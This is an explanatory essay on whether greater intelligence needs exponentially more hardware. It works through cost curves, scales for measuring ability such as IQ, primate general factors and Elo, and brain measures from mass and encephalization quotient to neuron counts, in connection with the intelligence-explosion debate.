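# Whether greater intelligence requires exponentially more physical resources

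## What the claim says and what would refute it

Some people argue that greater intelligence requires exponentially more physical resources, because each further step in intelligence multiplies the hardware a mind needs by a constant factor. Intelligence here means how well an animal, a person or a machine solves problems on some stated test. Physical resources are whatever a mind consists of or runs on, such as brain tissue, energy or computation. If they are right and the factor is large, say ten, a mind one step above ours would need as much hardware as ten human brains, and a mind two steps above ours would need as much as a hundred. Minds far beyond ours would then need more hardware than anyone could provide.

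The question matters most to a debate that the statistician I. J. Good opened in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". If greater intelligence required exponentially more resources, that process would stall. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out the sceptical case in order to dispute it. The sceptic argues that, for most interesting tasks in computer science, a linear gain in performance takes an exponential increase in computing power, because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially and searchers find the easy ones early. Engineers might then build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, yet millions of copies of it would get only logarithmically more done than one. Yudkowsky recalled hearing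 people use an argument of this kind to dismiss superhuman machines altogether, but he had no reference for it and knew of no serious, extended defence of the pessimistic outcome.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He still expects astonishing economic growth. A LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. According to the post, an average IQ test question goes from one that few people can answer to one that most can over a span of about 50 IQ points. An average AI benchmark goes from mostly failed to mostly solved when "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, increases about tenfold. The post treats these two ranges as equivalent,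 so each additional 50 IQ points requires ten times as much effective compute. By this estimate, a machine with an IQ of 1000 would need about 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute than one with an IQ of 100, and an IQ somewhere near 2000 would be out of reach for any machine that the solar system could power.

The numbers in this version of the claim are uncertain. The post's range is 25 to 100 IQ points for each tenfold increase in resources, so an IQ of 1000 would take between 9 and 36 orders of magnitude more resources. By the post's estimate, the whole solar system could provide about 25 orders of magnitude more than today's stock of AI chips, before any gain from better algorithms, so reaching that IQ could be anything from comfortably possible to impossible. One commenter also objects to the method because people publish benchmarks that current systems have not yet solved and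 make them hard enough to last a while, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving.

### What counts as a resource

Most of the evidence on the claim comes from animals, so discussing it requires a few biological terms. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends its own across junctions called synapses. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, by the novelist Ramez Naam, gives the human brain a hundred billion neurons and well over a hundred trillion synapses, which are old, round figures.

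The cortex is the outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and much of perception, planning and reasoning depends on it. It makes up most of the mammalian pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. All vertebrates have a pallium, but birds lack the six-layered sheet that mammals have, so a comparison between a crow and a monkey has to use the whole pallium. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain beneath the cortex, helps to co-ordinate movement. It holds most of the neurons in a human brain, so a whole-brain count is a poor guide to the number of neurons involved in thinking.

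The genome is the complete DNA that an organism inherits. Biologists measure its length in base pairs, the matched chemical units that form the rungs of the DNA ladder. Genome length counts as a resource because a more intelligent brain might need longer instructions.

### The three cost curves

Write R for the amount of some resource and I for ability. Exponential cost then means

R = R₀ · b^I

where R₀ is the resource at zero on the ability scale and b is the factor that each added unit of ability costs. Turned round, the formula reads I = log_b(R/R₀), so ability is the logarithm of the resource. Polynomial cost means

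R = c · I^k

where c is a constant. Doubling ability now multiplies the resource by 2^k: by 4 if k is 2, by 8 if k is 3. Linear cost is the case k = 1, in which twice the ability takes twice the resource.

The table applies the formulas to three brains, with the scales set so that a brain of one billion neurons has an ability of 1 on every curve. The exponential row assumes that each additional unit of ability requires ten times as many neurons.

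| Cost curve | Ability at 1 billion neurons | At 10 billion | At 100 billion | Neurons needed to double the ability of the largest brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (b = 10) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 trillion |
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 400 billion |
| Linear (k = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 billion |

As the last column shows, doubling the ability of a brain of roughly human size takes a thousand times as many neurons on the exponential curve and four times as many on the quadratic one. The rows also suggest a test. If resource requirements grow exponentially with ability, each tenfold increase in hardware *adds* the same amount of ability, whereas if they grow polynomially, each tenfold increase *multiplies* ability by the same factor. Diminishing returns don't distinguish the two, because the quadratic curve has them as well. On that curve, the ninety billion neurons between the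 second brain and the third add far less ability per neuron than the nine billion between the first and the second.

Small differences in size also don't help much in telling the two curves apart. Going from one billion neurons to two billion raises ability to 1.3 on the exponential curve and 1.4 on the quadratic one, a difference too small for any real test to distinguish from noise. At 100 billion neurons, the abilities are 3 and 10. A useful comparison must therefore span at least a factor of ten in hardware, and preferably several factors of ten. It also needs at least three data points, because each formula has two free constants and can fit almost any two points. Finally, equal differences in score must represent equal differences in ability, because a change of scale can turn one curve into the other.

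Whether an exponential hardware requirement is practical depends on the factor per step. If each step from an average person towards a genius required 20% more hardware, ten steps would require about six times as much, whereas a factor of ten per step would require ten billion times as much. Published guesses about the factor differ a good deal. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative essay from an AI safety organisation, estimates that ten times the effective compute adds around 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. That would be 18 points on an IQ scale, compared with the LessWrong post's 50, although in the Redwood estimate the same factor of ten also provides three times as many copies, each running a quarter faster.

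Resource requirements that grow polynomially can also be prohibitive. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI, uses the curves that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for language models and defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the model's error. The computation needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Showing that the resources needed for intelligence grow in a similar way would refute the exponential claim but not its practical conclusion.

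Graphs in this field often use a logarithmic axis, which spaces numbers by ratio, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If the resource is on a logarithmic axis and ability is on an ordinary one, the graph is a straight line when the resource needed grows exponentially with ability, and bends upwards when it grows polynomially. If both axes are logarithmic, polynomial growth gives the straight line instead. These graphs are easy to misread. For example, OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024 with charts on which accuracy at hard school mathematics climbs steadily as computation grows. Forethought points out that the computation axis is logarithmic, so the steady climb shows severe diminishing returns.

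### Three different costs

People who argue about the price of intelligence often have different prices in mind, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another.

On the plainest reading, the claim is that making the same kind of brain or program more intelligent by enlarging it takes exponentially more hardware. The evidence comes from animals whose brains share a plan but differ in size, and from artificial networks, which engineers can enlarge without changing anything else. If each tenfold increase in hardware raised ability by a larger amount than the last, that would refute the claim for that design. Equal gains would support it, but only for that design, since the need for so much hardware may show only that the method is wasteful. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point about AI in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where he wrote in February 2026 that the steady gains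 come from exponentially increasing inputs and that the growth of those inputs may be hiding fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms.

In the formula, a better design can lower R₀, which reduces the resources needed for every level of ability by the same proportion, or it can lower b, which reduces the factor by which resources must grow for each further step. Forethought holds that recent progress in AI algorithms has lowered R₀, cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but has left b unchanged. That is a modest advance by the standards of computer science. Still, if b is 10, a threefold cut each year adds about half a unit of ability per year without any added hardware. Yudkowsky expects larger gains because he thinks a better algorithm also raises the return on any hardware added later.

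This second requirement can be tested by comparing different designs, or early and late members of one lineage. If the claim is that higher intelligence *always* needs exponentially more hardware, however the design changes, a single clear counterexample can seriously weaken it. Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument when he replies that our ancestors became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size. The LessWrong estimate also belongs here, because effective compute combines hardware and design. In that estimate, better algorithms would supply perhaps five of the 18 orders of magnitude between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 1000.

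Another resource is the effort of finding the better design, whether by researchers, evolution or a machine improving itself. The sceptical argument that Yudkowsky reports shifts from the computing power that a task requires to this design effort, and concludes that an AI that invests work w in improving itself will gain only log(w). Reinvesting the gain then achieves almost nothing. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, the first round yields 3, the second raises that to 3.0013, and the third adds less than a millionth. Naam also argues from the difficulty of design that a self-improving machine's progress would soon slow, though he assumes that the difficulty rises less steeply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counters that feedback from automated research could outweigh the diminishing returns.

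Records of research effort bear on that dispute, and so does the time that evolution took over successive improvements. Neither can show what resources a finished mind needs to run. A design that takes a century to find may run on cheap hardware, and an obvious design may need the output of a power station. The claim about physical resources concerns the first two requirements, and it could be false even if every advance in design were harder to find than the one before.

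### The steps of the judgement

Testing the claim takes several steps, and the early choices limit what the later evidence can show.

1. Choose a scale for intelligence on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability.
2. Decide what to measure in a brain: its mass, its size relative to the body, or its neurons.
3. Compare test scores with that measure across as many species as possible.
4. Check the result against the awkward cases, among them birds, insects and extinct animals with large brains.
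5. Work out what extra neurons cost in energy and wiring, since that price could climb faster than their number.
6. See whether cleverer animals need longer genomes.
7. Look at the human lineage, and at differences between people.
8. Turn to artificial neural networks, where an engineer can change the amount of hardware and hold the design still.

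## Choosing a scale for intelligence

Neurons and computer chips can be counted, but ability has no agreed unit, and the choice of unit changes the shape of the curve relating resources to ability. The exponential formula R = R₀ · b^I becomes linear, R = R₀ · J, under a new score J = b^I. If b is 10, three animals that score 1, 2 and 3 on I score 10, 100 and 1,000 on J. Their brains, the problems they can solve and their ranking stay the same. Under a third score, b^(I/2), resources grow quadratically.

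An ordinal scale only ranks animals, so it can't show which curve relating intelligence to resources is right, because any stretching of the scale that preserves the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, equal differences in score also mean equal differences in the underlying quantity. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

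Testing whether resources grow exponentially with ability requires only an interval scale. Adding 5 to every score changes R₀, and doubling every score changes b, but the curve stays exponential. Testing for polynomial growth also requires a true zero, because polynomial growth describes what happens when ability doubles. If an analyst adds 5 to every score, R = c · I^k no longer fits. The analyst can treat the position of the zero as a third unknown constant, but needs more data to estimate it.

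### Percentages and IQ

The simplest score is the percentage of correct answers, but it is a poor one for this purpose because it has a floor and a ceiling. An animal choosing between two containers would score about 50% by guessing. Near 100%, few errors remain, so even a much better memory adds only a few points. Larger brains would then appear to bring smaller and smaller gains, whatever the true relation between brain size and memory.

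The choice of scale can greatly change how two species compare. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006), a large comparison of primate laboratory tests, includes a 1932 experiment by Tinklepaugh. Two chimpanzees and two macaques watched as food was put into one container of each of eight pairs, and after a delay they could search one container per pair. The macaques chose correctly 61% of the time and the chimpanzees 87%, so by percentage the chimpanzees were less than one and a half times as good. But if an animal remembers some of the pairs and guesses the rest, a score of 61% means remembering 22% of the pairs, or about 1.8 of the eight, and a score of 87% means remembering about 5.9. By that measure the chimpanzees were more than three times as good.

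The percentage of correct answers also varies with how the animals are trained. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which honeybees had to tell four items from eight. Bees that received only rewards scored 54%, barely above chance, and bees that also received punishments scored 64%.

IQ has a different weakness because it is based on rank. Test designers convert a person's rank in a reference sample to a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores about 98% of the sample gets 130. The bell curve is a convention, so the 15 points between 100 and 115 may not represent the same amount of problem-solving ability as the 15 between 130 and 145.

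The size of the population also limits the IQ scale. An IQ of about 195 corresponds to the highest scorer among everyone alive. An IQ of 1000, the figure in the LessWrong estimate, is 60 standard deviations above the average, where a bell curve would place about one person in 10^784. No population could define such a score, so the estimate uses a unit that has no meaning over most of the range it covers.

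More elaborate statistics don't remove the dependence on a population. Item response theory, for example, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that these ability estimates are relative to the population used to produce them, and that estimates from different populations aren't properly comparable even when both populations took the same test.

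### A general factor across species

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common component g. If species differed in the same way, a single number could stand for ability on the graph. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) looked for such a number in published reports of primate behaviour. They searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from earlier compilations. Because well-studied species have more reports of every kind, they corrected the counts for the number of publications on each species. This gave five scores for each of 62 species.

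They then applied principal component analysis, which puts the five measures on a common scale and finds the weighted sum, or component, that varies most across species. If the measures rise and fall together, this first component captures most of the variation. Each measure's loading is its correlation with the component. The loadings were 0.88 for tool use, 0.84 for extracting food, 0.82 for social learning, 0.75 for innovation and 0.74 for deception. The average of their squares, 65%, is the share of the variation that the component captures. Five unrelated measures would have given little more than 20%. When Reader and colleagues added group size and two measures of diet, these loaded mainly on a second component, so the first is probably not just a measure of how varied a species' diet is or how large its groups are.

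Apes averaged 1.55 on this factor, Old World monkeys −0.02, New World monkeys −0.26 and prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives) −0.48. Scores are in standard deviations among the sampled species, with zero as the average, so they can't show how many times cleverer an ape is than a lemur. Even the differences between scores are doubtful, because they come from counts of journal reports, and nobody has shown that such reports increase evenly with ability.

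Deaner and colleagues worked from laboratory tests instead. They collected 30 test procedures covering nine kinds of problem and ranked the genera (groups of closely related species) within each procedure. Their statistical model gives genus i in procedure j an unseen level of performance

Z = θ + η + ε

where θ is the general ability of the genus, η is its particular strength or weakness on that kind of problem, and ε is random error. Only the order of the Z values appears in the data. The distance between two genera has to come from how consistently one outranks the other: if they often change places they lie close together, and if one always wins they lie far apart. The unit comes from an assumption that general ability follows a bell curve across genera. Great apes clearly outperformed the other groups, and no genus was significantly better or worse at one kind of problem than its general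 score would predict. This is good evidence about the order of primates, but it says little about the spacing at the top. A genus that won every comparison might be slightly better than the rest or vastly better, and only the assumed bell curve would keep its score moderate.

Some experiments have failed to find a common factor. *A Modular Mind?* describes one in which Schmitt and colleagues gave macaques and baboons a series of physical and social tasks. The two species differed on particular kinds of task, in a way that a general factor could not explain. In another, Herrmann and colleagues tested children and chimpanzees in 15 areas and found that one factor could not account for the differences among the chimpanzees. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that statistical methods for reducing many measures to a few can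 mislead when researchers misapply them.

Much of the supporting evidence compares individuals within one species, which is different from comparing species. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested cotton-top tamarins, a small monkey, in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, and Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. A factor that separates able pigeons from less able ones doesn't provide a unit for comparing pigeons with tamarins. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, a single factor typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in studies of this kind, and it is unclear whether the same mechanisms produce it in different species. For example, animals may rely more on learned associations where people use rules.

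A general factor is probably good enough for ranking primates. It is much less suitable for fitting a cost curve.

### Measures with natural units

Some tests give results in units that mean something outside the test, such as the number of items an animal remembers. Tinklepaugh also led his animals through a series of rooms, each with a pair of containers. The chimpanzees scored 90% with ten rooms and the macaques 80% with five. After the same correction for guessing, the chimpanzees remembered about eight rooms and the macaques three. The ratio, 2.7, is fairly close to the 3.4 from the test with eight pairs in a single room.

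Even here a different unit is possible. Remembering eight choices between two containers means telling apart 2^8, or 256, possible arrangements, and each additional choice doubles that number. Resources that grow exponentially with the number of choices therefore grow polynomially with the number of arrangements. The advantage of a natural unit is that the number of choices and the number of arrangements are both definite quantities.

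Time is another natural unit. Other 1932 experiments in Deaner and colleagues' collection tested how long animals could remember where they had seen food hidden. Chimpanzees, macaques and gibbons performed above chance after delays of up to 120 seconds, the one gorilla up to 30 seconds, and capuchin monkeys up to 15 seconds. Yet according to Reader and colleagues, high general intelligence evolved independently in four groups, including capuchins. The length of an animal's memory measures only one skill, and a species that does poorly at it may be good at others.

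It can also be unclear what an animal's waiting time measures. The psychologist Jeffrey Stevens compared how long 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward rather than take a smaller one sooner. Large animals have slower metabolisms and longer lives, so they might wait longer without being any more intelligent. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, accepts such choices as tests of self-control, but not another popular test in which an animal must reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of bumping into it. That test offers no smaller, earlier reward to turn down, so Beran classes it as a test of inhibiting a movement.

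Bryer and colleagues used a better-defined measure, the Weber fraction (w), which is the proportional difference an animal needs to tell two quantities apart reliably. An animal with w = 0.2 can tell 10 from 12, while one with w = 0.5 can only tell 10 from 15. They estimated w for 33 species of birds and mammals from tests on 672 animals. In their model, an animal's impression of a quantity n varies around n with a standard deviation of w · n, and the animal makes a mistake when two impressions come out in the wrong order. If the impressions vary independently, an animal with w = 0.2 picks 12 over 10 about 74% of the time, and one with w = 0.5 does so about 60% of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points corresponds to a 2.5-fold difference in precision.

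Even with the Weber fraction, w, the shape of the curve depends on how ability is defined. Bryer and colleagues fitted a straight line between the logarithm of w and the logarithm of each neuron measure, which assumes a power law. The fitted neuron measure therefore grows polynomially with ability if ability means precision, 1/w, but exponentially if ability means the logarithm of precision.

### The chess example

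Chess ratings make the problem especially clear because they have an exact formula. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above an opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Rearranged, the odds E/(1 − E) equal 10^(D/400). An Elo rating is thus a logarithm of odds, and a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one.

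Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computation adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Each doubling then multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(60/400), or about 1.41. Since this is almost exactly the square root of 2, the odds grow as the square root of the computation. The table compares the enlarged program with the original.

| Computation | Gain in Elo points | Expected score | Odds |
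|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 67% | 2 |
| 16 | 240 | 80% | 4 |
| 256 | 480 | 94% | 16 |
| 65,536 | 960 | 99.6% | 251 |

The computation required grows exponentially with Elo rating, because every doubling of computation adds the same 60 points. It grows quadratically with the odds, because four times the computation doubles them. Measured by expected score, progress seems to have nearly stopped, because the first sixteenfold increase in computation adds 30 percentage points and the next 4,096-fold increase adds only 20.

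None of the columns is wrong. The Elo formula assumes that if one player has odds of two to one against a second, and the second has odds of two to one against a third, then the first has odds of four to one against the third. People can check this against real games. As far as it holds, Elo points form an interval scale, and odds against a fixed opponent form a ratio scale. Whether skill at chess requires exponentially more computation depends on which of the two we call skill. Deaner and colleagues' general score raises the same difficulty, since it also turns wins and losses into distances.

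### From fly to human

Informal comparisons between animals usually leave the scale unstated. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that computational limits will keep AI weak, the writer Gwern arranges animals by number of neurons: 250,000 for a fly, 71 million for a house mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. Gwern remarks that a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but is hardly 284 times smarter, and that a star-nosed mole, with 131 million, doesn't seem twice as intelligent as a mouse. Gwern concludes that adding neurons brought diminishing returns.

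Calling one animal "284 times smarter" than another assumes a ratio scale, with a true zero and a unit that applies to flies and mice alike. Most people would agree that the number is too high, which counts against linear cost on whatever scale they have in mind but doesn't favour exponential cost over polynomial cost. If cost is exponential, with each tenfold increase in neurons adding one unit of ability, the mouse is about 2.5 units above the fly and the human about 3.1 units above the mouse. If cost is quadratic, the mouse is 17 times as able as the fly and the human 35 times as able as the mouse. Intuition isn't precise enough to choose between "17 times" and "2.5 units".

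Intuitive judgments of intelligence may also be logarithmic. People and other animals tell quantities apart by their ratio, and if people judge intelligence in a similar way, a tenfold difference in ability could feel like one step. Resources that grow linearly with ability would then seem to grow exponentially to anyone who placed animals on a scale by intuition.

Gwern also shows that wording can mislead even when the scale stays the same. Naam says that each fixed addition of computation yields a smaller increase in intelligence than the last, which suggests that progress will level off. The same relation can be described as each doubling of intelligence requiring more computation than the last. This description gives no reason to expect a ceiling, and makes progress depend on how much computation is available.

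### Ability and its consequences

A small difference in ability can decide a contest, so results are a poor measure of the gap between the contestants. Gwern's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016 with a rating of 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If every game ends in a win or a loss, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Playing five games instead of one makes Carlsen's defeat almost certain without changing either player's ability.

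Something similar may be true of people. Gwern notes that the longest list of digits people can repeat backwards ranges only from about three digits to seven, although differences in intelligence go with large differences in education and income. This shows that large differences in people's life outcomes need not reflect equally large differences in ability. But digit span is only one skill, so its narrow range doesn't prove that human intelligence as a whole varies so little.

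The choice of scale can distort the argument about resources in either direction. Someone who measures ability by control of the planet will score humans far above other apes and conclude that greater intelligence requires few extra resources, since our brains are not enormously larger than theirs. Someone who expects ability to grow as the logarithm of computation may conclude that more computation will hardly matter. Altman's logarithmic relationship and his forecast of astonishing growth are compatible if the consequences of intelligence grow much faster than intelligence itself. How much faster depends on the situation. For example, a runner who is 1% faster than a rival may win every race, but gets home from work only 1% sooner.

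Before plotting animals' test scores against their neuron counts, researchers should decide what one unit of ability is, whether zero means having none of it, and why equal steps on the scale should count as equal. Further tests could then refute a claim such as "ten times the neurons adds two remembered items". A study that only ranks animals can show whether those with more neurons tend to do better, but it can't show whether the number of neurons needed rises exponentially with ability.

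## Choosing a measure of the brain: mass, relative size or neurons

The other axis of the graph needs a measure of the physical resources behind a mind. Biologists have used the brain's mass, its size relative to the body, and its number of neurons. These measures rank animals differently, and the same step in ability can correspond to a small increase in one measure and a large increase in another.

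### Brain mass

Mass is the easiest measure to obtain. Researchers can weigh a dead animal's brain, or estimate a brain's size from the cavity of a fossil skull. Mass also fits the plain sense of "physical resource", since an animal has to grow, feed and carry its brain tissue.

The problem with brain mass is that it ranks elephants and some whales above humans. A human brain weighs about 1.46 kg, an African elephant's 4.6 kg, a killer whale's 6 kg and a fin whale's 7.1 kg. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) also lists a hippopotamus's brain at 720 g and a giraffe's at 700 g, both heavier than a gorilla's at 574 g and a chimpanzee's at 449 g. Nobody has shown that a hippopotamus is more intelligent than a gorilla. Either some brains produce much more intelligence per gram than others, or much of a large animal's brain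 does something other than solve problems.

### Brain size relative to the body

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* lists several good reasons to expect a large body to need more brain tissue. A larger animal has more skin to feel with, and its nerve signals have further to travel. It compensates with larger neurons, thicker and better insulated axons (the fibres that carry signals out of a neuron), and extra circuitry for predicting its own movements while it waits for the signals to arrive.

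Simply dividing brain mass by body mass corrects too much. Across mammals, brains grow more slowly than bodies, so small animals have high percentages whatever their abilities. The Dutch anatomist Eugène Dubois studied this relationship in the 1890s, and in 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison turned it into the encephalization quotient, or EQ. It divides an animal's brain mass E by the brain mass expected for its body mass P, with both in grams:

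EQ = E / (0.12 · P^0.67)

The constants are Jerison's, as quoted in *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels*. With an exponent of 0.67, an animal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain 4.7 times as heavy. The expected brain mass is about 4.5% of body mass for a 20-gram animal and 0.07% for a five-tonne one.

For a person who weighs 65 kg (65,000 g), the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^0.67, or about 201 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,460 g, which gives an EQ of 7.3. For an elephant of five tonnes, the expected brain mass is about 3,690 g and the actual mass is 4,619 g, so the EQ is 1.25. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) cites similar values of 7 to 8 for humans and 1.3 for the African elephant, and gives around 3 for whales and dolphins.

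Humans come out far ahead, which helps to explain why EQ became so popular. But dividing actual brain mass by expected brain mass is hard to justify. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* explains that EQ was based on the idea that a body of a given mass needs a certain amount of brain for routine functions such as controlling temperature, and that any departure from this amount reflects a greater or smaller capacity to process information. If so, the natural step is to subtract the expected mass from the actual mass. The person then has about 1,260 g of extra brain and the elephant about 925 g, so the person's lead shrinks from nearly sixfold to about a third. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, that a high EQ should matter more in a larger brain.

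EQ also fails among primates, where comparison should be easiest. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, although great apes are better and more flexible problem solvers. A capuchin weighing about 3 kg with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of about 2.7, while a gorilla weighing about 120 kg with a 574-gram brain has an EQ of about 1.9. Outside the primates, the elephant has the same EQ as the walrus, the camel and the squirrel. In *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)*, Minervini, Accogli and colleagues (2016) calculated an EQ of only 0.38 for adult domestic pigs. These pigs were raised for meat, and fattening an animal lowers its EQ without changing its brain.

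Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, objects to the idea of an expected brain mass for mammals, because the exponent differs between groups and the expectation therefore depends on which animals the analyst pools. When Willemet fitted one line to monkeys, apes and insectivores together, the largest-brained monkeys and apes fell below the line and the smallest-brained insectivores above it. The study of squirrels found an exponent of 0.57 for its sample of squirrels and their relatives. If that exponent applied to all mammals, the human EQ would be 3.8 times the elephant's instead of 5.8 times. With an exponent of 0.75, it would be 8.2 times.

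Changes in body size can also make EQ misleading. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that brain size has lagged behind body size in carnivore evolution, so a species that had recently grown larger would have a low EQ for a while. It reports no such lag in primates, but AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (2026) describes an analysis by Robin Dunbar of the University of Oxford that supports a lag in some primate lineages. In some of these, brains later grew beyond the expected size.

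A simpler objection is that EQ is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the physical resources a brain requires. A shrew and a whale could have the same EQ even though the whale's brain weighed many thousands of times as much. We therefore can't work out from two animals' EQs how much more hardware the cleverer one needed.

### A correction based on differences within species

A body-size correction could still be useful if it removed the right amount of brain tissue. *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient* (van Schaik, Triki and colleagues, 2021) defines that amount by comparing animals that have the same body plan and cognitive ability but differ in size. The larger animals need some additional brain to run their bodies. A line through such animals on a graph of brain size against body size, with both axes logarithmic, gives the correction, and van Schaik and colleagues call its gradient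 the slope of cognitive equivalence.

Comparing species can't reveal this slope, because nobody knows in advance which species are equally able. It is better to compare adults of one species, since they share a body plan and presumably have about the same abilities. Researchers had tried this before and given up. Body mass is noisy (a well-fed animal is heavier but has no more brain), and this noise flattens the fitted line by an unknown amount.

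To get round the problem, van Schaik and colleagues chose primates in which males are much heavier than females and for which large samples exist. They averaged each sex and drew a line through the two averages, which cancelled out most of the noise. Their preprint, *A farewell to EQ*, gives a best estimate of about 0.27 for the slope. At that slope, males that weigh twice as much as females have brains about 21% heavier. The method assumes that the two sexes are equally able.

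On this slope, an animal with ten times the body mass is expected to have a brain only 1.9 times as heavy, compared with 4.7 times in Jerison's formula. This much weaker correction for body size puts the capuchin and the gorilla in the right order. Using the same round figures as before, dividing brain mass by P^0.27 gives about 8 for the capuchin and 24 for the gorilla.

The same division barely separates the person from the elephant, giving about 73 for the person and 72 for the elephant. The calculation isn't strictly legitimate, because the slope comes from primates and applies to animals that share a body plan. But it suggests that body size isn't the only reason elephants have larger brains than people without being more intelligent. Their brain tissue may also differ.

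Even among primates, researchers have not settled how to correct brain size for body size. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, conclude that brain and body size are linked both because they evolve together and because a larger body takes more brain to run. They add that nobody can yet estimate how strong either effect is. Lefebvre (2012), reviewing studies of primate brains, counted 26 different measures of encephalization in use. A researcher who tries several of them has a fair chance of finding one that fits their hypothesis.

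### Counting neurons

If tissue differs between animals, researchers can instead count neurons, the cells that process information. Until recently this was slow and unreliable. Researchers cut the brain into thin slices, counted the neurons in small areas under a microscope and estimated the total from those counts. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that a cell nucleus on the boundary between two slices may appear in both, so a simple count is too high. Neurons are also denser in some places than in others. Modern stereology, the statistical method for estimating totals from slices, avoids double counting but still depends on taking enough samples.

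In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a cruder and faster method, the isotropic fractionator. It turns the brain into a uniform liquid, so any drop is a representative sample.

1. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into parts such as the cortex and the cerebellum, and weigh them.
2. They grind each piece in a detergent solution, which breaks up the cells but leaves the nuclei whole. Nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus.
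3. They add a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, so that each nucleus glows under the microscope, and shake the liquid to keep it uniform.
4. They count the nuclei in at least four tiny samples of known volume. The average concentration multiplied by the total volume gives the number of cells.
5. They treat another sample with an antibody to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and check at least 500 nuclei to find what fraction are neurons.

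The number of neurons is then c · V · f, where c is the concentration of nuclei, V is the volume of liquid and f is the fraction of nuclei that carry NeuN. Suppose the piece of brain made 40 millilitres of liquid, a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 150 nuclei, and 30% of nuclei carry NeuN. The concentration is 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre, so the piece had 60 million cells, of which 18 million were neurons.

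Repeated samples from one piece agree well. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, the standard deviation between them was usually at most 10% of the average and never more than 15%. When researchers have compared the method with careful stereology on the same tissue, the results have matched. But the method destroys the tissue and with it any record of how the neurons were arranged. The antibody also misses some types of neuron because they carry little or no NeuN.

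The largest uncertainty comes from the small number of brains counted. For decades textbooks put the human brain at 100 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could not trace that figure to any study. The figure that replaced it, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 fractionator study of four men aged 50 to 71, whose brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. For a sample of four, the 95% margin of error on the average is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the true average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion.

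Goriely found only one other fractionator study of whole human brains, by Lent's group, on five women aged 71 to 84. They averaged 67.3 billion neurons, and the same calculation gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the other range. The women's lighter brains might explain part of the gap, although within this small group the lightest brain (1,014 g) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 g) had only 63 billion. Age and differences in laboratory procedure could also contribute.

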